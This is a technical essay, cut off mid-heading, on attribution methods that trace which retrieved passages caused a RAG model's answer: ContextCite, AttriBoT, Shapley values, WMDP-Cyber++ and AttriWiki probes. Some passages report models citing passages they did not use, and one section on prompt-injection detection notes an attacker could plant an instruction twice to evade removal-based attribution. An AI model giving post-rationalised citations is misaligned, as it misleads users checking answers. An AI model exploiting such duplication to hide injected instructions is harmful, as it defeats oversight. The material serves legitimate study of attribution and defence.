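Activation patching needs access to a model's internals and a carefully chosen pair of prompts. Someone checking a RAG assistant's answers usually has only the citations beside them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a passage that supports it. They call this post-rationalisation. In a cruder version, the model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

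### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues looked for this word-matching in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The added phrase contains no facts, so the citation should stay the same if it reflects a passage's content.

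When the phrase was added to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited that passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages the model had cited for some other statement and 12% for random documents.

The study tested only one model and had no control run without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with controls on Qwen2.5-7B. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the citation moved to the passage with the added words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The missing control can't explain why these rates are so far from the earlier 57%. The control rate in this version of the test is always zero, because deleting the added words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its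 original answer. Part of the gap may come from the citation format. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can add the new passage and keep the old one, while Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence.

In one of their examples, the model says that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The citation is therefore poor evidence of what caused the answer. But the model may have read the answer in the Ledger article both times, so we can't use this example or the 57% to estimate how often a model answers from memory. Khan and Bhuyan add that the cartoon passage did contain the planted words, so citing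 it could be an overly literal way of following the instruction to answer from the passages.

### Deleting sentences and fitting a line

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes parts of the context and measures how probable the original answer remains. It ignores the model's own citations and needs only the probability that the model gives to a fixed text. Cohen-Wang later led the work on AT2, which predicts the same effects from attention.

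1. Split the context into $d$ sources, normally sentences.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, one for each sentence, and delete the sentences marked 0. On average this deletes half of them.
3. Give the model the shortened context and record $f(v)$, the probability it assigns to the original answer, word for word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 32 times in all.
5. Fit a linear function to the logit of these probabilities,

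$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d,$$

and use the weight $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

The method uses the logit because a linear function can give values outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. To score one statement in a longer answer, it keeps the preceding words of the answer fixed and uses only the statement's own probability.

In one example, the context for a question about the weather in Antarctica has 98 sentences, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues must estimate 98 weights from 32 measurements. Ordinary least squares would have infinitely many solutions that fit the measurements perfectly. They instead use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable only if few sentences matter. They checked this by deleting sentences one at a time, and usually only a handful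 changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and deleting both had close to the sum of their separate effects.

### The refund and the capital

Suppose the shop's assistant gives "37 days" a probability of 0.98 with the refund page in the prompt and 0.001 without it. The log-probability falls by

$$\ln 0.98 - \ln 0.001 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats},$$

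where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose also that "Canberra" has a probability of 0.99 with the travel page and 0.97 without it. Now the drop is only 0.02 nats.

The refund answer depended on its page. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that the method won't attribute an answer from training to any part of the context, and "Canberra" looks like such an answer. But the model may still have copied "Canberra" from the page on the recorded run, since the 0.97 measures only what the model does without the page.

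The size of the second drop relative to the first depends on the scale. On ContextCite's logit scale, deleting the refund page lowers the answer's score by 10.8, from 3.9 to −6.9, and deleting the travel page lowers it by 1.1, from 4.6 to 3.5. The refund page's effect is about 340 times as large as the travel page's in nats but only about ten times as large in logits. The logit scale stretches small differences between probabilities close to 1, so a cut-off chosen on one scale can't be used on the other.

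### Testing the scores, and using them

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores with two measures. For the top-$k$ log-probability drop, they delete the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls, in nats. For the linear datamodeling score, they delete random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. The correlation is 1 if the sums and the probabilities rank the deletions in the same order.

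They applied both to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, text similarity and averaged attention. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. In further tests, attention rollout also did worse than ContextCite. When the sources were single words instead of sentences, the scores predicted the effects of deletions less well, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

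A method scores well on both measures if it predicts the effects of deleting sources. For $k=1$, the best possible method, by definition, is to delete each source in turn and pick the one whose deletion causes the biggest drop. Neither measure would count a source that the model used but could have done without, so good results on them are no evidence about the travel page.

The scores are still useful for checking and improving answers. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences than when it was given the whole context. Answering again from only those sentences also improved its accuracy on two sets of questions.

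The third application is detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 algorithmically optimised attacks, both very small samples. One of the failures on Phi looks like a correct attribution. The model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set fire to himself in protest rather than to the injected text. Phi refused to summarise that article even without the injection.

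ContextCite is well suited to injected instructions because nothing in the model's memory would produce the same behaviour. If an injected instruction makes the model begin its answer with a particular slogan, deleting the instruction removes the slogan. But an attacker can plant the instruction twice, so that deleting one copy leaves the other in effect.

### Fewer runs and smaller models

Leave-one-out, the simplest removal method, deletes each source on its own and scores it by

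$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context. It needs $d+1$ runs. The Wikipedia articles in ContextCite's tests have 166 sentences on average and up to 872. ContextCite's 32 runs avoid this growth by betting on sparsity.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, instead make leave-one-out itself faster, with three techniques that can be combined.

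- Caching uses the fact that each position in a transformer depends only on earlier ones. Deleting sentence 50 leaves the computation for sentences 1 to 49 unchanged, so the program can reuse it. This saves about half the work without changing the scores.
- Grouping deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the largest effects, and then deletes sentences only within those. On one collection of questions, a paragraph's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
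- A proxy, meaning a smaller model from the same family, scores the large model's answer in its place. Proxies of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave scores that correlated highly with those of a model with 70 billion.

Together, these approximations can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues judge them by whether they recover the sources with outstandingly large effects. That is a sensible test for finding the refund page, but a small proxy model is risky for telling whether an answer came from memory, because it may not know a fact that the large model does. Deleting the page would then make the answer much less probable for the small model but hardly affect the large one, and the method would attribute the answer to the page even though the large model could have recalled it.

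TracLLM is another removal method, designed for long contexts. Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason, and because published results already compared it with AttnTrace, an attention method they included.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides a method with a bound on its error, which none of these shortcuts has. The method gives each source a removal level $w_i$, where 0 leaves the source in place and 1 removes it from every attention head. In between, each head multiplies the source's share of attention by $1-w_i$, then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of the removal levels, and its Taylor series around the full prompt, where all levels are 0, describes the effect of any deletion. One backward pass gives the first-order terms for every source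 exactly. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm takes further derivatives of that gradient along random directions, called sketches, and averages the results. It also directly deletes the sources whose estimates are most uncertain.

The guarantee assumes stability. If $T^{(r)}$ is the table of coefficients of degree $r$, its overall size must satisfy

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0,$$

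with a bound $\alpha(B)$ that does not grow with the length of the prompt. Then about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out values to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$, with high probability and however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns about the model only through queries of this kind can need substantially fewer.

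So far this is mainly a theoretical result. With the constants in the proof, reaching an error of $\alpha(4)/16$ at 99% confidence takes about 19,000 runs, so deleting each token in turn takes fewer runs for any prompt shorter than about 19,000 tokens. In the experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model 12 short paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. After setting that paragraph aside and measuring its effect directly, they found that the coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires.

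A very confident model can violate the assumption. In the two-token example from the discussion of gradients, the recorded document has $u=1$ and the answer's logit is $20u$. If deleting the document sets $u$ to 0, the log-probability falls by 0.69 nats, but the first four terms of the Taylor series add up to only about 0.00002. The terms grow until roughly the twentieth, then shrink so slowly that no finite $\alpha(4)$ satisfies the stability condition. The theorem requires a finite $\alpha(4)$, so it does not apply to such a model.

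### Why two copies hide each other

Even exact leave-one-out values fail when the context contains the same fact twice. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be 1 if the first and second copies are present and 0 if not. The copies are interchangeable if the answer's probability depends only on whether at least one of them is left:

$$f(v_1, v_2) = g\bigl(\max(v_1, v_2)\bigr).$$

Deleting either copy alone changes the probability by $g(1) - g(1) = 0$. Deleting both changes it by $g(1) - g(0)$, which may be nearly 1. Each copy therefore gets a score of zero even if the answer depends entirely on the fact they share. Xu and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of this for two or more copies.

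Copies in real prompts aren't perfectly interchangeable, because their position matters and repetition can make a model more confident. To find out how much of the problem remains, Xu and colleagues built 400 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group contained a value, such as a name or a number, with zero, one or two extra copies, along with an unrelated distractor. The researchers kept the groups in which the model's output included the value for all three prompts, and checked whether each method scored the original value above the distractor.

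With no extra copies, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 92.9% to 96.6% across four models. With two extra copies, it fell to between 54.0%, barely better than guessing, and 68.8%, while ContextCite fell to between 64.9% and 90.4%. Replacing the original value with a different one did better, at 88.3% to 91.8%, probably because the new value contradicts the remaining copies and lowers the model's confidence.

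Leave-one-out also has trouble on ordinary prompts. Removing an input that matters sometimes has only a tiny effect, so the threshold must be low to detect most true flows. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold to miss 5% of true flows on Qwen3-8B, as they had for GIF, leave-one-out flagged 70.4% of the inputs that the outputs had not used.

### Removing sources together

Deleting both copies at once works if someone knows which passages repeat each other, but paraphrases are hard to spot, and testing every pair of 98 sentences would take 4,753 runs. MIRAGE's first step avoids this search by deleting all the retrieved documents together, which shows whether they mattered as a group but not which of them did.

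Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit instead. If we add the sources to an empty context one at a time, in random order, we can credit each with the change it makes to the answer's probability. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Leave-one-out counts only the orders in which the source is added last. With two interchangeable copies, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. An exact calculation needs the answer's probability for all $2^d$ subsets of the sources, which is impossible for 98 sentences, so one would have to sample.

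ContextCite's random deletions have a similar effect. If each source is present half the time, independently of the others, the best linear weight for a source is the average result with it minus the average result without it. With three interchangeable copies, the result is always 1 when the first copy is present. When it is absent, at least one other copy remains three quarters of the time, so the average result is ¾ and the weight is 1 − ¾ = ¼. The table gives each source's score in three idealised cases, with the total effect set to 1 and enough runs to ignore noise and the Lasso penalty.

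| Case | Leave-one-out | Linear fit to random deletions | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three copies, any one is enough | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Two different sentences, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This is a likely reason ContextCite did better than leave-one-out in the duplication test. Its weights still halve with each further copy, so with ten copies they would be 1/512, compared with a Shapley value of 1/10. With only 32 runs and a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, a heavily repeated instruction could easily disappear from the results.

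Two sources can each get a score of one half either because each could replace the other or because the answer needed both. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, so they are worth computing as well. If a sentence has a leave-one-out score near zero but a large Shapley value, the context probably contains a substitute for it.

Joint removal and Shapley values don't help when the substitute is in the model's memory. If the travel page is the only source in the context, there is only one order in which to add it, so its Shapley value is the same small change that leave-one-out measures. If an experimenter could delete "Canberra" from the weights as cleanly as a sentence from a prompt, memory would count as a second source, and each source would get about half the credit. WMDP-Cyber++ tests how attribution methods behave when the model has already learned the documents in its context.

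### Rewards based on removal

Removal effects can also be used to train a model to write better citations. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers does not improve citations. They tested three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with such rewards, and none followed planted words measurably less often than the original model. They suggest adding a penalty whenever planted words move a citation to another passage.

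*SelfCite* (2025), by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses a reward more like ContextCite's scores. Liaw and colleagues describe it as improving a model's citations with rewards based on removing context. If the reward is the fall in the answer's probability when the cited text is deleted, citing the refund page earns 6.9 nats. Citing the travel page for "Canberra" earns only 0.02, so training would barely encourage the model to cite it, even though the page would let a customer check the answer. If the shop's policy appeared on two retrieved pages, citing either one alone would also earn almost no reward.

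## WMDP-Cyber++, a test with documents the model has already learned

Adding knowledge to a model's weights is much easier than cleanly deleting a fact from them. One can train a model on some documents, later put the same documents in its context, and see what happens to the documents' attribution scores. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) did this with four attribution methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

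The motivating example is a question about pandas, a software library for data analysis. A page in the context correctly says that the command `df.append()` works in version 1. If the model learned this in training, the page gets a low score, like the travel page in the doubled case. Irrelevant pages also get low scores, and a tool that hides low-scoring pages would hide the pandas page too, which a programmer needs to check the answer.

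### How they built the prompts

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the multiple-choice questions behind the test, which measure knowledge that could help an attacker. To help researchers remove such knowledge from models, they also released two collections of GitHub text. The forget corpus covers offensive techniques such as firmware extraction, and the retain corpus covers general computing topics such as databases and operating systems.

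Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the retain corpus and never trained them on the forget corpus. They then wrote a context for each of 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

1. They cut both corpora into passages of 500 tokens.
2. They searched each corpus for the ten passages closest to the question and its correct answer.
3. GPT-4o rated these for relevance, and they kept the best three from each corpus.
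4. They shuffled the six passages, and GPT-4o rewrote them as one continuous document, with a marker at the start of each passage's content.

Each context in WMDP-Cyber++ has three learned passages, which come from the fine-tuning corpus, and three new ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Guessing gives 25%.

### Accuracy, rankings and source labels

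The measures of attribution quality use the share of questions answered correctly, rather than the probability of a particular answer. Let $A_{\text{none}}$ be the accuracy with no context, $A_{\text{full}}$ with all six passages, $A_{\text{top}}$ with only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ with those $k$ removed. Sufficiency and necessity are

$$U = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad N = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

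Suppose accuracy is 50% with no context, 70% with the full context, 65% with the top passages alone and 60% with the top passages removed. Then $U$ is 0.75 and $N$ is 0.5. Trinh and colleagues combine the two as $\sqrt{UN}$, which is about 0.61 here. They compute it on the original model, before fine-tuning stores the learned passages in its weights.

To see whether learning changes the scores, they rank the six passages once with the original model and once with the fine-tuned one. They compare the rankings by rank-biased overlap. If $O_d$ is the share of passages that the two top-$d$ lists have in common, this is

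$$(1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} O_d, \qquad \rho = 0.5.$$

The top passage gets half the weight. Identical rankings score 1, and rankings that differ only in the order of the first two passages score 0.5. The baseline for the results is about 0.33 rather than zero, because two unrelated rankings of six passages would get that score on average.

Source separation is the share of passages that a method assigns to the right source. The right source is memory for passages the model has learned and context for new ones. The measure covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. None of the four methods outputs a source, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into source labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as context if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as memory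 otherwise.

For ContextCite and TracLLM, let $s$ be the passage's positive score divided by the highest score in the prompt, and let $p$ measure how well the fine-tuned model recovers the answer with no context. The passage counts as context if $s$ is positive and $s \ge p(1-s)$, or equivalently $s \ge p/(1+p)$. With $p = 1$, any passage with less than half the top score counts as memory.

### Results for the four methods

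The table gives the ranking agreement and, for the single highest-scoring passage, the combined sufficiency and necessity.

| Method | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3-8B | Agreement, Qwen3-32B | $\sqrt{UN}$, Llama 3 8B | $\sqrt{UN}$, Qwen3-8B | $\sqrt{UN}$, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
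| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Agreement ranges from 0.34 to 0.56, and the lowest values are about what unrelated rankings would give. TracLLM chose the most useful passages in seven of nine combinations of model and $k$, but its rankings were among the least stable. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone recovered the full benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that benefit, so the other three passages could replace much of what the top three supplied.

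The differences between methods on Llama may depend on very few questions. All 18 sufficiency and necessity values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals. This would happen if the six passages had raised the model's number of correct answers by only eight, but rounding the accuracies to whole percentage points before dividing could also produce it.

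Source separation stayed close to the 0.5 of guessing for every method and model. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama.

### Why learned facts lower a removal score

The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning. All three depend on how much less probable the answer becomes when text is missing from the prompt. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.90 with a passage and 0.30 without it, the removal score is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.30 \approx 1.10$ nats. If fine-tuning raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95, the score falls to 0.04 nats.

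No probability exceeds 1, so the score has a ceiling:

$$\ln p_{\text{with}} - \ln p_{\text{without}} \;\le\; -\ln p_{\text{without}}.$$

If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.95 without the passage, the passage can raise the log-probability by at most about 0.05 nats, even if the model copied every word of the answer from it. Part of the shift for ContextCite may come from the scale, because Trinh and colleagues describe fitting log-probabilities, whereas the original method fits logits. On the logit scale, the same example falls from 3.0 to 1.7.

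TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, because the method doesn't test what the model would have answered without a passage. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds the method around a look-up table made from the context. Each token in the context has an entry that pairs it with a vector for the words before it. For example, the travel page might supply an entry that pairs "Canberra" with the vector for "The capital of Australia is". To trace a token of the answer, the program computes a vector for the question and the answer up to that token, then finds the entry with the nearest vector. The look-up succeeds if that entry's token is the one the model wrote.

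The program then divides the credit for this success among the entries according to their Shapley values. Memory is not in the table, so it can't be given any credit. In the version that Trinh and colleagues tested, the vectors come from the model's last layer, and fine-tuning can change the scores only by changing those vectors.

The travel page would therefore score well whether or not the model already knew the capital, and even if the model had ignored the page. TokenShapley detects matching text, which is closer to showing that a passage supports an answer than to showing that it caused the answer. Xiao and colleagues report its best results on tests of this ability. On QuoteSum, a collection where people marked the passage behind each short answer, it chose the right passage for 91% to 93% of answers. In one of their examples, about the quarterback with the most wins in American football,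 it gave the right sentence a score of 16.8 and a sentence about a different player's former "record for wins" 2.83, probably because of the similar wording.

TokenShapley's overall spread of scores was stable, yet its rankings agreed no better than ContextCite's did. The fall in removal effects can't have caused TokenShapley's ranking changes. Fine-tuning alters a model's vectors in many ways, and the experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would have shown how much reordering happens anyway.

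The original and fine-tuned models must also have given different answers to many questions, since their accuracies without context differ by 34 and 43 points. If each method explained its model's own answer, some of the rankings ought to differ.

### Why the older measures missed it

ContextCite's two evaluation measures, the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, are both based on the effect of removing sources from the context, which is also what most of these methods compute. A method therefore does well on both measures when it gives a score of zero to a page stating a fact the model already knows. ContextCite itself notes that a source can support a statement and still score low if the model knew the fact from pretraining.

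Trinh and colleagues ran these measures on ordinary question-answering and summarisation data. On Llama's answers to Wikipedia questions, ContextCite had a datamodeling score of 0.97, compared with 0.39 for TokenShapley. The order was different on the accuracy-based measures: on Qwen3-8B with three passages, the harmonic mean of $\sqrt{UN}$ and ranking agreement was 0.47 for TokenShapley, 0.45 for TracLLM and 0.43 for ContextCite. TracLLM had the best average over all settings.

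How much worse TokenShapley performs than ContextCite may depend on the implementation. When Xiao and colleagues deleted the sentences TokenShapley chose from news articles, the drop for Llama was 73% as large as ContextCite's with 64 runs. In the new tests, the corresponding figure for a single source was 13%.

Comparing the same model before and after it learned the material exposed the problem. Switching from probability to accuracy would not have been enough, since sufficiency and necessity are also measured by removing passages. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B is right 96.8% of the time with no context, so there would be almost no accuracy gain from context to divide among the passages.

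### Objections to the test

Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same knowledge, so a faithful method should rank it the same before and after. This is doubtful under Worledge and colleagues' causal definition, because a passage the model no longer needs may have less influence, and a lower score would then be correct. Trinh and colleagues' criterion suits someone who wants to cite supporting evidence. For someone tracing causes, low agreement between the two rankings doesn't prove the method wrong, but it does show that one can't interpret a score without knowing what the model had already learned.

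The source labels have a related weakness, because they record where a fact was available but not which source the model used. A learned passage is in both the prompt and the weights, so the model may have read the fact in the prompt. The source test also keeps only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no context, so deleting any passage, learned or new, should make little difference. Every item therefore resembles the doubled case, and removal scores were unlikely to separate learned passages from new ones whatever the model did.

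The practical warning still holds despite this objection, because an overseer who sees a low score usually doesn't know whether the model could also have answered from memory. But we can't tell from this result whether these methods could distinguish an answer the model could only have read from one it could only have remembered. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses data in which each answer is available from only one of these sources.

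More basically, the passages may not contain the answers at all. *SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning, searched the forget corpus for keywords from the correct answers and found a match for 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. It inspected five matches by hand, and four were coincidences. For example, one question is about the checksum a C program prints, but the matching document only contains the word "checksum" in an error message. The resulting estimate that the corpus could teach about 10–15% of the questions is rough because it relies on those five matches. Still, if most of the new passages don't contain the answer, a method may lose points for correctly giving them no credit.

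The fine-tuned model's 96.8% is surprisingly high for knowledge learned from the retain corpus, which covers general computing. Li and colleagues measured 51.8% for GPT-4, and about half of their original cybersecurity questions require reading assembly code, functions or network packets. Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and correct answers in the source test as drawn from the training data. If the model memorised those answers directly, it knew them without getting them from the learned passages. The fall in removal scores would still be real, but the source labels would be of little use in explaining why the model answered as it did.

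The two corpora are also less distinct than their labels suggest. *ICCU* (2026) notes that the knowledge tested by WMDP substantially overlaps with pretraining data, so the new passages are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured an average single-word overlap of 27.5% between the cybersecurity corpora. This is weak evidence of shared facts, because any two texts about computing share vocabulary.

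The rules for turning scores into labels are simple, and a poor cut-off could hide a useful signal. Trinh and colleagues tried every threshold on the two 8-billion-parameter models and found an AUROC of about 50%, so a better cut-off would not have helped. A method that combined the scores with other information, such as the model's hidden states, might do better.

Finally, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. In Llama, these matrices changed only the attention part of each layer, not the feed-forward networks, where many researchers think much of a model's factual memory is stored. Knowledge from pretraining may be stored differently, so the changes in ranking might not carry over to it. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other kinds of fine-tuning. The ceiling on removal scores applies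 however the model learned the fact, because it requires only that the model give the answer a high probability without the passage.

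## AttriWiki, a probe that reads the source from hidden states

On WMDP-Cyber++, attribution scores were hardly better than guessing at telling learned passages from new ones. A probe uses the model's hidden states instead, meaning the vectors in its residual stream. It is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe takes a hidden vector $h$ and computes

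$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for answers from memory and close to 0 for answers from the context. With $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 1, and the probe gives memory a probability of 0.73.

The probe's mathematics is easy, but its training labels are hard to get because someone has to know whether each of thousands of answers came from the supplied context or from the model's memory.

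### Labels from contradictions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, got their labels by contradicting the model. They first recorded how a model completed a fact, such as Elvis Presley's citizenship. They then put a false version of the fact before the same query, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They labelled the answer as context if the model continued with "Japan" and as memory if it repeated its original answer, and they discarded any other answers.

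The probes are linear classifiers trained on activations from four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested on kinds of facts that were missing from the training data. The highest accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. A control probe on the first token of the prompt had about 50% accuracy, as expected, because that token comes before the false statement and so can't reveal how the model will respond to it.

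The models usually followed the prompt, so memory answers were scarce and only about 2,000 balanced examples remained. Accuracy varied across random samples, in some cases with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. Memory answers were also more common for subjects that appear often in training text, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise famous names. The control doesn't rule this out, because the token "Bill" alone doesn't identify Bill Gates.

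A more basic problem is that these probes may detect how a model resolves a contradiction. In the doubled case, the travel page and the model's memory agree, so there is nothing to resolve. Tighidet and colleagues say their method doesn't cover sources that agree. The classifier that Kahardipraja and colleagues trained on copying heads has the same limitation.

### One source at a time

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer avoid contradictions by making only one source available for each answer. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, builds the examples from about 20,000 Wikipedia pages.

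1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, such as people or places.
2. The pipeline tests whether the model under study can recall each name. It uses a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. If the model succeeds once, the name counts as known.
3. If the name is known, GPT-4o mini deletes every mention of it from the passage. If it is unknown, the name stays and GPT-4o mini deletes a different one, so that signs of editing don't give the label away.
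4. The pipeline adds a cue such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named" and records the hidden states while the model completes it.

If the model writes "Mary Shelley" when the name is nowhere in the prompt, it must have recalled the name. If it failed all three recall tests and now gives the right name, it very probably copied the name from the prompt.

The recall tests could still miss some stored facts, so a fact labeled "unknown" may be in the weights. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and asked for the same facts in different formats, including multiple choice and true-or-false questions. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format but not in another, even though it handled the second format well for other facts. AttriWiki's tests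 and its final prompt all ask the model to produce a name, so the mismatch should be smaller there.

### Scores on AttriWiki

The pipeline produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models. Brink and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer, a linear probe on a learned mixture of all layers, and a small neural network on such a mixture. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes so that both count equally.

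| Model | Last layer, first answer token | All layers, first answer token | All layers, end of the name | Neural network, end of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

When reading the first answer token, the all-layer linear probes relied most on layers 16 to 21 in models with 28 or 32 layers. Information about the source is therefore easier to read in the middle of the network than at the end.

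Two classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67. They could do better than chance because known and unknown names tend to appear near different words. Words for countries and nationalities were more common around known names, and phrases such as "born in" were more common around unknown ones. The probes scored much higher, so the wording of the passages alone doesn't explain their scores.

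However, neither text classifier compared the answer with the passage. A program that searched the prompt for the answer would recover nearly all the labels, because the pipeline leaves the name in for one class and deletes it for the other. It would fail only on some of the 10–12% of answers that the model worded differently from the original name. A probe could therefore reach a macro-F1 of 0.96 by detecting only whether the answer is in the prompt, and not whether the model took it from there.

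### Unfamiliar questions and misleading passages

Without further training, the all-layer linear probe correctly identified the source of 92% to over 99% of answers to ordinary questions from SQuAD and WebQuestions. Each SQuAD question came with a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only questions the model couldn't answer without it. The WebQuestions questions came with no passage. The correct label was therefore "context" for every SQuAD question and "memory" for every WebQuestions question, so a program that only checked whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored 100% on both.

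To test whether the probe was merely detecting a passage in the prompt, they paired random paragraphs with questions the model could answer from memory. The probe labelled 92% of these answers as memory, so it was doing more than that. Searching the prompt for the answer would also pass this test, since a random paragraph rarely contains the answer.

The most informative check used paragraphs that contained the right answer in an unrelated context, as a page about Canberra's nightlife contains "Canberra". On Llama, the linear probe was right 72.4% of the time, and the neural network 54.1%. Presumably the correct label was "memory", so a text search for the answer would be wrong every time. This is the best evidence that the linear probe detects more than the presence of the answer. The neural network seems to have learned mostly to check whether the answer is present, even though it scored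 slightly higher on AttriWiki.

But 72.4% is well below 92%, so having the answer in the prompt probably still biases the linear probe toward "context". The labels are also less certain in this test, because Brink and colleagues did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant. A model could copy a name from an unrelated sentence, or the sentence could trigger recall of the name from memory.

They also compared their linear probe with the method of Tighidet and colleagues on contradictory prompts. Across the three models, the new probe had a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 and the older one 0.64 to 0.76, although the new probe had never seen a contradiction in training. The result depended heavily on the subject. On facts about companies and their products, which are almost absent from AttriWiki, the new probe scored 0.37 on Mistral, 0.54 on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, where the older probe scored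 0.76. A shop's refund policy is even further from an encyclopedia than those facts are, so the high scores are weak evidence of how the probe would do on the refund case.

### The 87.1% labelled "context"

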